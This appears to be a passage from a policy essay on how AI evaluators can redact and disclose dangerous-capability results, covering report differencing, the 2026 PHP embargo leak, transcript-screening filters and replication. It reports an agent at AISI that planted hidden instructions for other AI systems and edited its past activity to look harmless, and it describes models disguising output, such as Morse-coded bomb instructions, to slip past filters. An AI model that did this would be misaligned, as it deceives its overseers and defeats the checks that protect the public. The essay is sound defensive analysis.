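Information that is already public can pose an attention hazard. Someone who wants to do harm has many options and has to search for a good one, and a report that ranks known methods by how well a model carried them out would shorten that search. The test method can be sensitive too. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that ways of drawing more dangerous abilities out of a system could be risky to share, so the specialist should also read the part of the report that explains how testers prompted the model.

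Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices them may infer that the idea is valuable. A report that names 19 products and blacks out the twentieth carries this risk. Describing all 20 equally vaguely, for example as "widely used server software", would be safer because none would stand out.

Bostrom doesn't estimate how common or serious these harms are, so his categories aren't enough to decide whether to publish. A checker still has to ask what the report would let a capable attacker do that they couldn't do before.

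### Two reports and a withheld task

Differencing, in which a reader subtracts one published table from another, also works on evaluation reports. Suppose a developer's report lists 20 products that its model attacked and gives a score of 12 out of 20. An outside evaluator later reports on the same runs but omits one product whose maker hasn't fixed the flaw, listing the other 19 and a score of 11 out of 19. Neither report alone links a result to a product, but anyone who compares the lists can name the missing product, and subtracting the scores shows that the model broke into it.

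Redacted transcripts have a similar weakness. If two organisations each black out an independently chosen tenth of the same transcript, a reader with both copies is missing only about a hundredth of it. Everyone who releases a transcript should therefore use the same cuts. A facility can still mark each copy to trace leaks, as long as the marks don't change what is hidden.

A TRE can't check a new table against everything ever published, but an evaluation facility publishes much less. It could keep a register of every result released for each set of tasks, including results from the developer and other evaluators, and check each new report against it. In the example, the evaluator could have published only the developer's original score until the maker fixed the flaw.

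### Telling the software's maker first

When an agent finds a new flaw in someone else's software, the evaluator has to tell the people who can fix it while keeping it from attackers. Security researchers do this through coordinated disclosure. According to the PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026), the details stay private until a fixed version exists and users can protect themselves. The maintainers finish the fix, release it, publish a description of the flaw and only then announce it widely. An agreement to stay silent until a set time is called an embargo.

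The Foundation supports PHP, a programming language used by roughly 70 per cent of websites. Its own embargo failed in October 2026. The case is useful to evaluators because researchers had found the flaws with help from AI and several parties leaked different kinds of information.

According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer found the first signs of the more serious flaw in 2024. Nobody knew then how to turn it into an attack, and the security team couldn't agree on a fix, so the work stalled repeatedly. On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported a way to use the flaw to run code on a server without logging in. OpenAI reported the same underlying flaw that day. Fixing it then became the Foundation's top security priority.

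The embargo held until about 15:00 UTC on 20 October, when the flaws' catalogue numbers began circulating online. An anonymous post had also appeared on a technology forum, and screenshots of it spread before it came down (Daubois, 2026, *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*). A security firm, watchTowr, then publicly confirmed that the flaws were real. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that Calif mistakenly published a video of its working attack, and that copies circulated after Calif deleted it. The next day Chainguard, a software distributor that had received the fix in advance, released it early, which let attackers study the fix to find the flaw while other users were still waiting for it.

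These leaks fit Bostrom's categories fairly well. The catalogue numbers and watchTowr's confirmation contained almost no technical detail, but attackers could learn from them that a search would succeed. The video showed that an attack was possible and revealed some details. Chainguard's release contained the data.

The PHP team published the fix at 14:00 UTC on 21 October, about a day ahead of schedule and 23 hours after the first leak, instead of about 48. Greig reports that the team couldn't publish it sooner because it was still packaging the fix. In the meantime, companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. Daubois found that the rumours were right about the severity but wrong about most of the details that would have helped people protect themselves. For example, the most repeated advice applied to only one of the two flaws. Rumours can therefore alert attackers without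 helping defenders much.

Sources disagree about whether anyone attacked before the fix. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt four days before it. Chainguard's chief executive said that reports of attacks justified the early release, but *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) disputes those reports. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates mass activity to shortly after the fix. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that website owners had largely avoided mass hacks as of 30 October.

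### What evaluators can learn from the PHP leak

Seventy-one days passed between Calif's report and the fix. An evaluator whose agent had found the same flaw in August would have had to keep it out of every report for ten weeks, including any table with a separate row for web languages. The evaluator should also have given the PHP team the working attack, because the team had struggled to act on a flaw that seemed only theoretical.

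An embargo can't last indefinitely, though. Calif and OpenAI reported the same flaw on the same day, so others with capable models could have found it too. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, explains that the companies wanted secrecy because modern models can produce exploits quickly. That speed also makes a long embargo risky, because anyone who finds the flaw independently could soon exploit it while users are still exposed. An evaluator and a software maker should agree on a publication date, and on what they will do if the flaw becomes public sooner.

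Releasing a fix doesn't make the exploit safe to publish. Greig cites an analysis that found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them (about 15 per cent) on versions that no longer receive fixes, although not all of those systems were necessarily vulnerable. An evaluator could reasonably publish the result once a fix is out and keep the exploit restricted for much longer. A pathogen protocol has no maker to notify and no fix to wait for, so coordinated disclosure can't provide a date when the protocol becomes safe to publish.

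### Software as a checker

Specialists can't read every transcript, so a facility's staff will want software to screen them first. Suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain something hazardous, and a filter catches 95 per cent of those while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the rest. Anthropic's nuclear classifier caught about the same share of harmful prompts in its test. The filter would flag 194 transcripts, 99 of them harmless, and miss five hazardous ones. A stricter setting might catch 99 per cent of the hazardous transcripts but flag 10 per cent of the harmless ones. It would miss only one, but specialists would have 1,089 transcripts to read, which would take one person about nine weeks at 20 minutes each.

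Either filter setting is useful for deciding which transcripts to examine first, but neither is good enough to approve a release alone, because even one missed protocol could be a disaster. A facility should let a filter block outputs but require a person to approve every release.

These figures also apply only if the model isn't disguising its output to get past the filter. The Singapore Consensus mentions a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions to people who asked in Morse code, which nobody discovered until after the system was released. A model could also translate a passage, replace key terms with harmless ones or spread instructions across several files that each look innocent. A filter that reads files one at a time would probably miss instructions spread across several.

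An agent might attack the checker. During the July incident at AISI, an agent planted hidden instructions where it reasoned that other AI systems might read and obey them. When someone publicly challenged its malicious code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. An AI checker has to read text from agents like this one, and that text could include instructions to approve the file. A second checker built on the same model would add little protection, because the same trick would probably work on both.

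Restricting the form of what leaves the facility is safer than searching free text for dangerous content. A scoring program outside the sandbox can release a number, and a person can write the summary without copying the model's words. Rewriting destroys most hidden codes, because they depend on exact wording or spacing, but it doesn't remove a dangerous idea that the writer understood and repeated.

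An AI checker can work under the same restriction. In ExploitGym, a judging agent reads the full transcript and the files the model made, then decides whether the attack used the intended flaw. A facility could keep such a judge in its own sandbox and let it return only "yes" or "no". A manipulated judge could still give the wrong answer, but it couldn't pass on an exploit.

### How evaluators redact their reports now

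Developers and evaluators have no single standard for redaction. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts for *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which makes the most specific proposal for biology and chemistry tests. It advises developers to leave sensitive details out of the public report, give them to an independent third party such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that party. Four of the eight authors worked at METR or SecureBio, which test models and could be asked to provide such statements.

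Most of what McCaslin and colleagues want in a report is harmless to publish. Their checklist includes the number of questions, the exact version of the model, the safeguards in place during the test, the uncertainty in the score and what result would have changed the developer's conclusion. These details wouldn't normally help anyone build a weapon, so information hazards are not a good reason to omit them. The items that are harder to publish safely are the sample question and answer, and a detailed account of how testers got the best performance from the model.

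*Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes that reports also disclose how the evaluator decided what to withhold, which audiences received the results and when, and whether any evaluations went unreported. The last item matters because a developer can mislead readers by leaving out a test that went badly, even if the report contains no redactions.

Current arrangements differ in who decides what to remove from a report. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report* and let it publish without their approval. In another engagement, OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the work's scope and terms. The first arrangement gives readers more reason to trust the report, but it relies on the evaluator to recognise a hazard. An evaluator that specialises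 in software might miss a dangerous detail in a chemistry transcript. A facility could let the developer object to a passage and have an outside specialist decide whether to publish it.

For sharing between developers and evaluators, Charnock and colleagues suggest cutting sensitive details that aren't central to the result, sending high-risk reports only to evaluators with strong security, and using non-disclosure agreements. An agreement may discourage a deliberate leak but doesn't prevent theft, so a workable protocol depends much more on the evaluator's security than on the agreement.

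An evaluator can fit what it publishes to the needs of different readers, as AISI did when it disclosed its own incident. AISI told GitHub, the site its agents had misused, before it told the public. The two worked together to remove what an agent had left there and to notify users the agent had contacted. AISI then published a short account for general readers and a longer technical report.

Redactions would be easier to judge if each one were labeled with a reason. A reader who sees a black box can't tell whether it hides a pathogen's details, a trade secret or an embarrassing failure. Labels such as "hazard", "commercial" and "personal data" would reveal little of the hidden content, and a reviewer with the unredacted report could check their accuracy. If a label would point to an unpatched product, the evaluator could describe the report's redactions as a group.

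### If nobody else can repeat the test

Scientists normally trust a result more after someone else has repeated the experiment. Outsiders can't repeat an evaluation if the evaluator withholds the tasks, transcripts and methods. McCaslin and colleagues warn that other industries have used flawed or selective evidence to make products look safe. Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests, and the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. An AI developer could similarly hide a failed safeguard and claim that it withheld the information for security reasons.

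One reply is that reviewers can repeat the work inside the facility. Hurel and colleagues cite an industry body that says the purposes of outside evaluators include confirming that a developer's tests were sound and checking its safety claims with independent methods. Evaluators need access to the model and the evidence to do this, but the dangerous parts don't have to be published.

A reviewer could choose transcripts at random, grade them without seeing the original marks, and ask to see runs the evaluator excluded. If 59 randomly chosen transcripts contain no grading errors, the reviewer can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 5 per cent of all transcripts contain errors, since 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.048. The reviewer should also rerun some tasks with new prompts, because regrading the old transcripts can't show whether the original testers drew out the model's full ability. The reviewer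 could also compare the public report with the complete one and state publicly whether the cuts changed the conclusions.

Publishing everything about an evaluation wouldn't guarantee that others could replicate it. Wang and colleagues packaged ExploitGym so that others could rerun it, but they tested the leading models with safeguards disabled, under special access programmes. They needed Anthropic's help to get the results for Claude Mythos Preview. A researcher who had all 898 tasks but no such access couldn't repeat the tests of the leading models, which were the most important part of the experiment.

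The reply works well for the narrow question of whether a published score is correct. It is weaker as a substitute for open science, where a critic nobody thought to invite may spot the mistake. A few reviewers with similar training can miss the same mistakes, and a developer that chooses them can avoid the most sceptical candidates. The public also has to trust the reviewers. An outside body should therefore choose them, and they should be free to publish disagreements without the developer's approval.

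Evaluators could publish a set of harmless tasks that resemble the secret ones, along with the model's scores on both. Other researchers could then repeat the harmless tasks and look for errors in the method. Their results would be weaker evidence about the secret tasks if the harmless ones were easier, or if later models had trained on them.

For exploits, an evaluator can also delay publication. It could publish a cryptographic hash of the full report on the day it announces a result, then release the report once owners have had time to install the fix. Readers could then check that the report matches the hash. The evaluator should add a long random string to the report before calculating the hash. Otherwise, an attacker who could guess the rest of the text could find out which of 500 products the model had broken into by trying each name until the hash matched.

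Delaying publication doesn't make a pathogen protocol less dangerous. For tests that produce one, review inside the facility may be the only replication that ever happens, so it matters more who chooses the reviewers.
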